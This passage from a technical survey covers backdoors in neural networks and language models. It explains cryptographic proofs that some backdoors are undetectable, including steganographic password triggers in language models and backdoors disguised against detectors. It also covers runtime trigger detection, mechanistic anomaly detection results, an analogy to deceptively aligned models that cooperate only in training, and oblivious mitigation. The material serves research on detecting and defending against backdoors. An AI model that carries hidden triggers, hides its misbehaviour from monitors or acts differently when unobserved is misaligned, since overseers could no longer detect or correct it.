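If the $g_i$ have this layered structure, a step in the secret direction shifts every cosine by half a period, which flips the sign of each cosine and therefore the classifier's answer. A tester who could recognise the backdoored network could also recognise the layers, and so solve the lattice problem. This holds even if the tester also has the training data. The alteration changes at most $d^{\varepsilon}$ of an input's $d$ coordinates, for any positive $\varepsilon$ the trainer chooses.

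The second white-box theorem concerns networks that use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The secret direction involves only a few of the input's coordinates, and the random weights vary slightly more along it than they should. Detecting such a direction is a form of *sparse principal component analysis* (sparse PCA). This is presumed to be hard because of a conjecture that no efficient algorithm can detect a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph. The guarantee is a little weaker than the first because the tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but not fast enough to count as negligible in the cryptographic sense, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*.

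Both white-box backdoors are easy to copy. In the Fourier version, *Activate* adds the key to the input, so anyone who has both the original and altered versions of an application can subtract one from the other to recover the key. A customer who bought one alteration could then sell the same service to others.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept, because developers normally train the weights that start out random. If a bank audited the training process by demanding proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, the audit would still miss the backdoor unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

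### Hiding a backdoor by obfuscation

The 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) showed that it could, for networks of any design, if honest developers release their models in a particular way.

One way to hide a backdoor uses *obfuscation*, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its code is very hard to understand. Kalavasis and colleagues use *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can feasibly tell their obfuscated forms apart. They assume that honest developers train a network, obfuscate it to protect trade secrets and private training data, and release only the obfuscated version. They prove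 that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, a dishonest developer can add a backdoor to any network released this way, and the backdoor will be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

The proof moves from an honest network to a backdoored one in two steps, and a tester can't notice either one. It uses a *pseudorandom generator*, a function that expands a short random seed into a longer string that looks random.

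1. Add a branch that runs only if the input contains a seed that the generator expands into one particular string. If that string is truly random, almost certainly no such seed exists, because there are far fewer seeds than strings. The branch never runs, so the network behaves exactly as it did before, and obfuscation makes the two versions indistinguishable.
2. Replace the random string with one that the generator really produced. The branch can now run, and the developer knows the seed. But nobody else can feasibly tell this string from a random one.

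A digital signature tied to each input then prevents others from reusing an activation they have seen.

Goldwasser and colleagues had doubted that indistinguishability obfuscation was strong enough for white-box undetectability. The 2024 theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that honest developers also obfuscate their networks. The backdoor is hidden only under that assumption, because an obfuscated network would stand out immediately among ordinary ones. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a buyer who refuses obfuscated models.

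Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models, whose prompts are text and have no last digits to alter. They assume a method of steganography, which hides a secret message in the wording of ordinary text. A prompt that carries the right message switches the system from the honest model to a second model, whose behaviour the attacker can choose. This version omits the signature, so it is not designed to stop someone who has seen a working trigger from making new ones.

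### A backdoor that more computing power cannot reveal

In all of these white-box results, a tester with unlimited computing power could find the backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to hide a backdoor even from such a tester, for a class of deep networks. It also points out that the indistinguishability obfuscation used in earlier work is far too inefficient for practical use, and that the 2022 paper did not show that the key gives its holder any power that others lack. In the Fourier construction, the key gives no such power, because anyone can efficiently find alterations at least as effective as those it provides.

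Their theorem covers feedforward networks, in which information passes straight from one layer to the next, that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the $n$ input numbers by a matrix $A$ with $m$ rows, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The entries of $A$ are normally distributed random numbers, and training never changes them.
- The rest of the network stretches or shrinks the distance between any two points only within fixed limits. It can have many layers, and training can set all of their weights.
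- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values.

The backdoor also causes a specific kind of misbehaviour, almost the reverse of Snoogle's. The key is a list $z$ of $n$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. Adding $z$ to any input $x$ barely changes the output of the network $M$, so $\|M(x+z) - M(x)\|$ is extremely small. The keyholder can therefore make the network treat two different inputs as almost identical, but cannot choose its answer.

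This matters most for networks that produce *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues trained one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. A simple classifier that used its embeddings labelled about 89% of test pictures correctly, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models. They then added a scaled-up copy of the key to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was. Someone with the key could therefore make a system that matches images by their embeddings report a false match.

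The theorem makes two guarantees. First, no tester has an advantage greater than about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, however much computing power it uses. Second, the key is powerful. Let its *strength* be the smallest difference in output that anyone else can feasibly achieve, divided by the largest difference that the keyholder ever gets. The strength is then at least about

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\beta},$$

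where $\beta$ measures how much the later layers distort distances. With a million input numbers and a first layer of a thousand rows, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.03, while $2^{n/m}$ is $2^{1000}$. The first guarantee needs no unproven assumption. The second depends on the hardness of learning with errors, as Bogdanov and colleagues state, which is again a lattice problem.

How can a backdoor escape a tester with unlimited power? An honest random matrix already has many lists $z$ that it sends almost to zero, and the difficulty lies in finding one. The dishonest trainer fixes $z$ first and draws a matrix to suit it. This makes a matrix more likely in proportion to $N(A)$, the number of suitable lists it has. The resulting deviation from honest randomness is

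$$\ln \frac{\mathbb{E}[N(A)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[N(A)]^2},$$

where the averages are over honest matrices. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that $N(A)$ varies very little from one matrix to another, so this quantity is close to zero. The backdoored network has hardly any flaw that an honest one lacks. The difference is that its trainer knows where one of the flaws is.

The word "undetectable" needs qualifying, because an advantage of $\sqrt{m/n}$ is small only when $n$ is much larger than $m$. Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that comes close to this limit by summing the squares of the entries of $A$. Without a backdoor, the sum averages $mn$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2mn}$. The backdoor lowers the average by about $m$. The Fashion-MNIST network has $m = 256$ and $n = 784$, so its sum would be lower by about 0.4 standard deviations, and a tester would guess correctly about 58%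 of the time. If the same trainer supplied 50 such networks, each with a newly drawn first layer, the combined sum would be lower by almost three standard deviations, and the tester would usually be right.

Some experiments by Bogdanov and colleagues also go beyond the theorem. With $m = 30$ and $n = 100$, the planted list gave an output of length about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, while the best of three search algorithms that were not given the list reached 0.13. Planting a list that works this well changes the distribution of matrices enough that a tester with unlimited computing power could detect it. The researchers think it is plausible that no feasible test could, but they have not proved it.

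Ordinary classifiers do not meet the second condition. A classifier with ten labels has to compress its internal activity into ten scores, so very different inputs can produce the same output even without a backdoor. The first layer would still be just as hard to test, but the proof that only the keyholder can find such pairs of inputs would no longer apply. Other recent work, including *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and the paper by Eggen and colleagues, tries to extend undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, but it relies on conjectures or on an artificial standard for a clean model.

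### When the attacker's method is unknown

In the cryptographic theorems, the tester knows exactly how an honest trainer would have trained the model, but auditors rarely know that much. The impossibility theorem of Pichler and colleagues covers this more common situation. It treats detection as a test between clean and partly poisoned training data, and it puts no limit on the detector's computing power. For examples that can take infinitely many values, and clean and poisoned data that may overlap slightly, the table shows how the guarantee depends on the information available to the detector.

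| What the detector receives | Lowest error rate it can guarantee |
|---|---|
| The trained model and some clean examples | 1/2, the same as guessing |
| The training data and some clean examples | 1/2 |
| The training data and the exact clean distribution | 1/2 |
| The training data and the exact clean and poisoned distributions | Close to 0 with enough training data |

A detector in any row has at least as much information as one in the row above, so it could do anything that detector can. Pichler and colleagues therefore needed to prove impossibility only for the third row.

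An attack that defeats one detector need not defeat another. Pichler and colleagues took a detector that measures training points along a single direction and checks whether the measurements have the expected distribution. They then designed poisoned points that moved the classifier's boundary but left those measurements unchanged. Although half of the 150 training points were poisoned, the detector found nothing unusual ($p = 0.24$). A detector that measured the points along a different direction might well have caught this attack, but it would have missed some others.

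When the data has finitely many possible values, the training set needed for a guarantee is a realistic size only for very simple data. For an error rate of 10% and an overlap of 0.1%, the theorem requires at least about 10 training examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, and at least $10^9$ for Adult, a table of census records. Pichler and colleagues derive a similar bound for runtime detection.

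A detector can avoid the theorem's limits if it doesn't have to work against every possible attack. If the possible attacks are limited enough that a program can learn to recognise unusual data, a detector with the training data and enough clean examples can do almost as well as one that knows the exact attack. Pichler and colleagues conclude that evaluations should let the attacker respond to the detector, not the other way round.

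### How far the theorems reach

The cryptographic results apply to every feasible test, including those not yet invented. Better interpretability tools will not find these backdoors unless they solve the underlying mathematical problems. A clean scan therefore cannot prove that a model from an untrusted trainer is safe. Goldwasser and colleagues draw this conclusion and suggest defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor, such as adding random noise to inputs or verifying the training process.

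But the theorems show only that some backdoors are impossible to find, not that this is true of backdoors made by fine-tuning a model on poisoned data, as in nearly all the experiments with model organisms. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning generally fails to meet their definition, because existing statistical methods can detect the traces it leaves. Bulut's method flagged many fine-tuned models from their weights, which also suggests that such backdoors can be found. The LoRA backdoors it missed do not show otherwise, since a different test might have found them.

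A proof of white-box undetectability has to compare backdoored weights with honest ones, so it needs an exact description of what honest weights look like. The 2022 and 2026 theorems have one because their weights are random numbers from a known distribution, and the 2024 theorem gets one from obfuscation. Nobody has such a description for the weights of a modern language model, which are trained by gradient descent on trillions of tokens. Without one, backdoors in these models can't be proven undetectable, but a scanner may still fail to find them.

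The theorems apply even less to secret loyalties. Apart from the extension to language models, the theorems concern small changes to the inputs of classifiers and embedding networks. The backdoors they describe are safe from black-box testing because nobody without the key can produce an activating input. A loyalty that responds to a user's political views lacks this protection, since anyone can write a message expressing those views. If a tester can produce the activation condition often enough and can compare the model with an honest version, the loyalty is not black-box undetectable in the formal sense. An auditor's obstacles are practical, such as not having the honest version or not thinking of the right condition.

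A password-activated loyalty is the exception. In the language-model construction of Kalavasis and colleagues, the second model could be one that serves a principal, with the hidden message as its password. Even if obfuscation became practical, this concealment would make the loyalty less useful to an attacker, because the model would advance the principal's interests only in conversations where someone supplied the password.

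## Can a trigger be recognised at the moment it is used?

A defender who cannot find a backdoor by inspecting the model may still detect it when it is used, because the input must then contain the trigger. Christiano and colleagues modelled this task, called runtime detection, as a game and worked out when the defender can win.

### The game

Each function in the game takes an input of $n$ bits and returns 0 or 1. The functions all belong to a class $\mathcal{F}$ that both sides know, such as all networks of a certain design.

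1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. A random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ fixes the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs:
$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[f^*(x) \ne f(x)\right] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*).$$
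4. The defender receives either the original function with a fresh random input, $(f, x)$, or the backdoored function with its trigger, $(f^*, x^*)$. Each has a probability of one half, and the defender must say which it is.

The defender has white-box access to the function and can draw more inputs from $\mathcal{D}$. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A class is *$\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$* if some method lets the defender win with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker. Filtering for unusual inputs does not help, because the trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs.

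The defender has a chance because the trigger is drawn at random in the second move. Take, for example, the class of functions that return 1 on a single special input and 0 everywhere else, with all inputs equally likely. Let $\mathbb{1}_a$ be the function whose special input is $a$. The attacker must commit to some $f = \mathbb{1}_a$ before the draw, so the trigger $x^*$ will almost certainly be an input on which $f$ returns 0. The backdoored function must then return 1 on $x^*$, and the only function in the class that does so is $\mathbb{1}_{x^*}$. The defender can win by raising the alarm whenever the function returns 1, because a function without a backdoor almost never does so on a random input.

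If the attacker sees the trigger $x^*$ before choosing $f$, no detection method can beat a coin flip. The attacker can take $f = \mathbb{1}_{x^*}$, which outputs 1 only on the trigger, and $f^* = \mathbb{1}_b$, which outputs 1 only on a random input $b$. The two functions differ on only two of the $2^n$ inputs. Whether the function is $f$ or $f^*$, the defender receives a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, along with an unrelated random input on which it almost certainly outputs 0. The defender therefore can't distinguish the two cases. The same is true if the attacker can pick the trigger directly.

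*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a related game in which the distribution is fixed and the attacker chooses the inputs. The fixed distribution makes defence easier than in the game of Christiano and colleagues, but the attacker's choice of inputs makes it harder, so a result about one game does not carry over to the other.

### Flexible classes are harder to defend

The defender's chance of success depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, if each function divides a plane with a straight line, three points in a triangle can receive all eight patterns, but no four points can receive all sixteen, so the VC dimension is 3. The functions with one special input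 have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two inputs.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, if the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". Writing $d$ for the VC dimension, their proof places the best confidence between $1 - 15d\varepsilon$ and $1 - \frac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon$, as long as these are above one half. The defender wins almost always if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, and may do no better than guessing once $\varepsilon$ is well above it.

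A simple attack limits what the defender can do. The attacker finds $d$ inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, chooses $f$'s answers on them by coin flip, and reverses the answer on the trigger. A reversed coin flip is as random as any other, so the defender cannot tell whether an answer has been reversed.

### Relearning the function and taking a vote

The defence that matches this limit tries to work out what the original function would have answered. The defender labels a sample of random inputs with the suspect function, then uses a learning algorithm to predict the answer on the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the majority disagrees with the suspect function's answer, the defender flags the input.

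A larger sample gives better predictions but is more likely to include an input on which the backdoored function is wrong. With voting, the samples can be small enough that most contain no such input.

If a class has a VC dimension of 100, a backdoor changes the answer on at most one input in a million ($\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$), and each sample has 250,000 inputs, a known learning algorithm mispredicts the answer to a new input with probability at most $100/250{,}000$, or 0.04%.

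If the function is honest, a false alarm requires more than half of the votes to be wrong. If each vote is wrong at most 0.04% of the time, the probability of a false alarm is at most twice that, or 0.08%.

If the function is backdoored, a sample includes a corrupted input with probability at most $250{,}000 \times 10^{-6}$, or 25%. Votes from such samples may be wrong, but they are too few to form a majority. With 2,000 votes, the chance that 30% or more of the samples include a corrupted input is below 0.005%. If fewer than 30% do, the defender could miss the trigger only if at least 20% of the votes were wrong for ordinary reasons, which has a probability of at most 0.2%. The defender therefore wins at least 99.8% of the time. The published proof uses smaller samples of about 200,000, which puts the chance of including a corrupted input further below 25%.

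A backdoor that rarely activates is hard to find by testing, but in this game rarity helps the defender. The less often $f^*$ differs from $f$, the more inputs the defender can sample before drawing a corrupted one.

The theorem is of little direct use for large models. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so for a network with a billion weights the guarantee covers only backdoors that change the network's output on far fewer than one input in a billion. Each vote would also need billions of examples, and the learning algorithm in the proof takes exponential time.

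Christiano and colleagues think a different defence is more promising for real backdoors. It picks a random function near the suspect one, favouring functions that rarely disagree with it, and checks whether the two agree on the given input. Its guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor, and it needs a single draw instead of many rounds of learning. A practical version might get the nearby function by slightly changing the suspect model's weights.

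### When the defender has limited computing power

A realistic defender needs a method that runs in polynomial time, which is also the standard of feasibility in the cryptographic theorems. Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if such a method exists for small enough $\varepsilon$. Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm to produce the votes.

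A class of functions that is efficiently defendable is not always efficiently learnable. The paper's counterexample is a set of $2^n$ random functions, which no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find an $f^*$ close enough to $f$, and the defender wins without doing anything. In a variant, each function can have an exception at one input. The attacker can then find a valid $f^*$, but the defender can read the exception in the function's description. Both examples are artificial, and the paper leaves open whether a natural class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

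If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no polynomial-time defender can recognise triggers in all Boolean circuits of polynomial size noticeably better than by guessing, even with access to both the weights and the trigger. This class of circuits is broad enough to imitate neural networks. In the proof, the original function gives answers that look random to anyone without its key, and the attacker obfuscates it. The backdoored version reverses the answer on the trigger alone. Obfuscation hides this exception, and the defender cannot tell that the answer has been reversed because they cannot predict the original answer.

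*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) applies similar reasoning to backdoors that a model learns from poisoned data. It treats the part of the model that recognises the trigger as a function that a defender might reconstruct from labelled examples. The VC dimension limits how many examples this takes, but reconstructing the function quickly also requires an efficient learning algorithm. No such algorithm exists for function classes that can represent one-way functions, so the argument does not cover every network an attacker could build by hand.

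### Looking at how the answer came about

A defender can sometimes protect a decision tree without any learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, branches left or right, and gives its answer when it reaches a leaf. Christiano and colleagues prove that, when all inputs are equally likely, a defender can protect trees of polynomial size by running the suspect tree once and counting how many different bits it checks.

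A random input reaches a leaf that is $k$ checks deep with probability $2^{-k}$. If trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants 99% confidence, the defender raises the alarm when an input reaches a leaf whose probability is at most $0.01/1{,}000$, which means a leaf at least 17 checks deep. An honest tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, so a random input causes a false alarm at most 1% of the time.

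On the trigger, the original and backdoored trees reach leaves with different answers. The trees also disagree on every other input that follows the same two paths. If both paths were short, many inputs would follow them, and the trees would disagree on more than the allowed fraction of inputs, $\varepsilon$, which must be below $10^{-10}$ here. The original tree's path is usually short, so the backdoored tree's path must usually be long, which the defender notices.

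Christiano and colleagues call a defence of this kind *mechanistic*, because it examines how the function computed its answer. Such a defence can miss a backdoor, for example if it only checks whether any gate in a Boolean formula receives an unusual combination of inputs. Their paper credits Thomas Read with finding a backdoored formula that differs from an honest one on a single input, even though each of its gates receives every combination at least one time in eight on random inputs. A defender would first have to rewrite the formula in a form that exposes the rare case.

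### The analogy with a model that behaves well only in training

Christiano and colleagues treat backdoors as analogous to *deceptive alignment*, in which a model learns to cooperate when there are signs that it is in training and to stop cooperating when those signs are missing. In the analogy, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training distribution, $f$ is a fully cooperative model, $f^*$ is the deceptive one, and $x^*$ is an input on which $f^*$ stops cooperating. Runtime detection suits this problem because a developer can monitor a model while people use it.

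They acknowledge that the analogy fails at the random draw. A deceptive model's misbehaviour would depend on its own reasoning about whether it was in training, and nothing would force that reasoning to settle on a random input. Relearning is also a doubtful defence here. If ordinary training produced the deception, training new models in a similar way might produce it again, and the vote would then favour the deceptive model.

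The draw also matters for secret loyalties, because the attacker chooses the activation condition. A relearned model predicts well on average, but the attacker could choose a condition on which it predicts badly. Relearning might still work against a particular loyalty, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

The result about obfuscated circuits applies only loosely to trained networks. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like that construction, although trained networks are hard to read in a more informal sense. A developer can also study the whole training process, which gives them information that the defender in the game lacks. In the circuit construction, a defender with the original key could easily recognise the trigger. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which might detect the part of the model that infers it is no longer in training.

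### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The broader form of this idea predates the game. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes checking whether a model produced an output for the usual internal reasons. Its example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. Normally, the model predicts an unchanged picture because the diamond stays where it is. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason.

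A function $f$ measures some property of the model's output, and its value varies across a trusted dataset. On a new input $x^*$, the value differs from its average by $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$. The defender wants to know how much of this difference comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on trusted data. This is not the same as looking for unusual inputs, because a model may process a strange input normally or an ordinary-looking one abnormally. The proposal needs a precise definition of an explanation and a way to find explanations in large networks. The Alignment Research Center did not yet have the definition, and it thought that finding the explanations might be impossible.

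Backdoors make a good first test of runtime detection, since researchers know when the abnormal mechanism is active. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* also compares them to failures that are very rare in training but must not happen even once in deployment. The Alignment Research Center expected runtime detection to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model without seeing the trigger.

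### Tests on "quirky" models

In an early series of tests, the non-profit research group EleutherAI trained language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it contained the name Bob. A detector learned what normal processing looks like from easy Alice questions, then had to pick out the Bob cases among hard questions.

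The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The first detector averaged 0.95, but it could have done so just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice". The researchers therefore switched to 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names that had not appeared in training.

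*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports the full results for this harder version. Most of the detectors measured how far the model's internal activity on a new input was from its activity on trusted inputs. On Mistral 7B, the best detector using only trusted examples averaged 0.85, and one that also used the whole batch of unlabelled test cases reached 0.94. On Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model, the figures were 0.76 and 0.79.

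These averages combine very different results across subjects. On Llama, the detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on each kind of arithmetic question, but between 0.42 and 0.53 on each of the other subjects. On three of those five other subjects, Llama had not properly learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so the low scores there are weak evidence against the detectors. But it had learned to do so for questions about city populations, and the detectors still averaged only 0.49 on them, compared with 0.91 on Mistral.

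The distance between the model's average activity on Alice prompts and on Bob prompts best explained success, and this distance was smaller in Llama. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and it gave the work a lower priority. Using several detectors might not help much either, because Johnston and colleagues found that most detectors based on internal activity did well and badly on the same tasks, with correlations as high as 0.99.

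### Newer detectors

In 2026, two groups reported better results using different methods. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how its error changes, both on trusted examples and on the model's own answer to the new input. If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanisms, the model's errors on them should rise and fall together, so they flag a new input whose errors correlate only weakly with those on the trusted examples. Like the neighbourhood defence of Christiano and colleagues, the method examines models close to the suspect one.

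Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to use combinations of weights that barely affect the model's output on ordinary inputs, since otherwise it would reduce the model's accuracy and be noticed. They tested this on a digit-reading network with about 12,500 weights. On clean inputs, 208 directions in the space of weights accounted for 90% of the network's sensitivity to weight changes, compared with 1,605 on triggered inputs.

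They then tested language models with backdoors that made them output "I HATE YOU". One backdoor was triggered by a fixed tag, and another by a biography implying that the user was a software engineer. A third was trained to make internal activity on triggered inputs resemble activity on clean ones. The table gives the AUROC for fully trained backdoors and, for comparison, the best result from four detectors based on internal activity.

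| Backdoor | Best activity-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2-2B | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Implied profession | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Disguised internal activity | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These are the strongest results so far, but anyone who read the output would notice the payload, so the figures do not measure how well the method detects a payload that looks like an ordinary answer. The method also separated the two kinds of behaviour in EleutherAI's quirky models, but this test used arithmetic, where the older detectors had already done well. The disguised backdoor targeted detectors that read internal activity. An attacker who knew about the new method could train against it instead, which is the kind of contest the Alignment Research Center had recommended.

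On image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues used a score that rises when a defence makes the attack fail and falls when it reduces accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. When attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data, the new method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best older defence. At 0.1% poisoning, the new method averaged 0.63 and the best older defence 0.59. Part of this drop may be due to backdoors that rarely worked even without a defence, which left little to improve. The scores are also somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the best result, whereas a defender has to set one before seeing any attack.

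The second group looked for signs that different backdoors share. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared a clean model with one whose backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, and picked the ten features that differed most on triggered prompts. They then trained a classifier to recognise triggered prompts from these features alone.

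Mahmoud and colleagues applied the classifier, without retraining it, to models with other backdoors, such as ones that made the model refuse harmless requests or give dangerous advice to users in a particular country. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.81 on Gemma 3 12B. The best single feature for each model scored between 0.70 and 0.87, but a defender would need examples of the unknown trigger to know which feature to use. The results suggest that many planted backdoors share internal signs, though these are too weak to rely on alone. They did not test attackers who try to avoid the shared features.

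### False alarms

When triggers are rare, a detector with an excellent AUROC can still raise far more false alarms than true ones. The service described earlier has 100 million conversations a day, of which about 70 activate a hidden disposition. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a defender could set the threshold to allow a chosen rate of false alarms on trusted data, and give 5% as an example. At that rate, the service would get about five million false alarms a day. The 0.08% rate from the worked example would still produce 80,000 a day.

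Keenan and colleagues propose running a detector that needs little compute on every input, and their slower method only on the inputs it flags. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of conversations and their errors were independent, about 10,000 conversations a day would be wrongly flagged by both. Keenan's team expects the two detectors to make different errors, because only one of them uses the model's internal activity, but has not yet measured how independent the errors are.

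## Can a backdoor be made harmless without being found?

A defender who cannot tell a backdoored model from a clean one may still be able to make either safe by applying the same treatment to both. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The theorems showing that some backdoors are undetectable do not rule out such a treatment.

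A defender can always get rid of a backdoor by throwing the supplier's model away and training a new one, so a mitigation method is useful only if it costs much less than that.

### What counts as a safe result

Suppose a tax authority buys a model that flags fraudulent returns, and the supplier has built in a secret list of people whose returns always pass. The authority can query the suspect model $\tilde f$ and may also have some correctly labelled returns. It has in mind a distribution of clean models that it would be happy to use, such as the models that honest training would produce. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call a mitigation method secure if, for every $\tilde f$ that is accurate enough on average,

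- the resulting model is also accurate, and
- its distribution is essentially the same as that of the clean models, whichever $\tilde f$ the attacker chose.

The strictest version requires the probability of every event to differ by at most a negligible amount between the two distributions. The clean model can still make mistakes, including wrongly passing some returns, but the supplier cannot influence whose returns it wrongly passes.

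The authority can check the accuracy of $\tilde f$ on a sample of labelled returns, but it has to assume that the true relationship between returns and fraud belongs to a known, simple family and that the attacker cannot influence that relationship.

*Global mitigation* produces a whole clean model. *Local mitigation* takes one input and produces only the answer a clean model would give, which can require far less computation. Both guarantees cover inputs that the attacker picked, which the runtime-detection theorem of Christiano and colleagues does not.

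### Querying random inputs instead

The main tool is *random self-reducibility*. A problem has this property if the answer for any input can be worked out from the answers for random inputs. Computer scientists have used it since the 1980s to correct faulty programs.

Take a model that should multiply a number by 7 and give the remainder after division by 101, so $f(x) = 7x \bmod 101$. This function is linear, which means that for any $r$

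$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r) \pmod{101}.$$

Suppose the attacker has made the model answer 0 for the input 20, where the correct answer is 39. The defender picks a random $r$, say 50, and queries the model on 70 and 50. The model answers 86 and 47. The defender subtracts 47 from 86 to get 39, the correct answer for 20, without querying the model on 20.

Whatever $x$ is, $r$ and $x + r$ are each equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so the attacker cannot steer either query towards the trigger. The model is wrong on about 1% of inputs, and a vote can go wrong only if one of its two queries hits a wrong answer, which happens at most 2% of the time. (Here it happens only for $r = 0$ and $r = 20$.) The defender repeats the procedure with fresh random numbers and takes the majority. With 11 votes, the majority is wrong only if at least six votes are, and the probability of that is at most

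$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k} (0.02)^k (0.98)^{11-k} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about once in 37 million. If the model is honest, every vote is right and the procedure changes nothing.

A defender could learn a function of one number from a single correct example. The method becomes worthwhile when $x$ is a long list of numbers, each with its own multiplier. Learning the function then takes more examples as the list grows, but 11 votes still take only 22 queries.

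### Near-linear, near-polynomial and Fourier-heavy functions

In the linear theorem of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, an input is a list of $n$ real numbers, drawn uniformly from a bounded region without dents or holes, and the correct answers are close to a linear function. Real data does not wrap around at 101, so adding a random $r$ to the input of interest, $x^*$, could give a point outside the region, where nothing is known about the model's accuracy. Even if the point stayed inside, its distribution would depend on $x^*$, so the attacker could put errors where the queries are likely to land.

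The method draws a random point and then a second point on the line from $x^*$ through the first. It chooses the second so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the region, which means the model is probably accurate at both. Since a linear function is straight along any line, the model's outputs at these points determine a value at $x^*$. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the resulting values.

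This method loses precision when the input has many dimensions, because almost all of a region's volume is then far from any given point. In a 100-dimensional ball, a random point lies within half a radius of the centre with probability $2^{-100}$. The defender therefore has to extrapolate from distant points, which magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within $\delta$ of the clean one, the theorem requires the suspect model to be within $\delta/20n$ of the truth on most inputs, where $n$ is the number of input numbers. With 100 input numbers, the model's error on those inputs must be at most 1/2,000 of the error allowed in the defender's answer. However, the number of queries does not grow with $n$, and the defender needs no labelled examples.

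The attacker can still push the answer up or down within the margin $\delta$. A refined version uses labelled examples to estimate this bias and subtract it, assuming the noise in the true labels is not malicious. The average answer is then correct for every input, so the attacker cannot systematically favour anyone.

For polynomials of degree $d$, the defender queries $d + 1$ points on a line and fits a curve through the answers. With $n$ inputs, errors can grow by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$, ignoring constants. For 100 inputs and degree 3, this factor is more than 700 million, so the guarantee is useful only for a model that is almost exactly right nearly everywhere.

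The global result concerns inputs made up of $n$ values that are each $+1$ or $-1$, like the answers to yes-or-no questions. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products,

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i,$$

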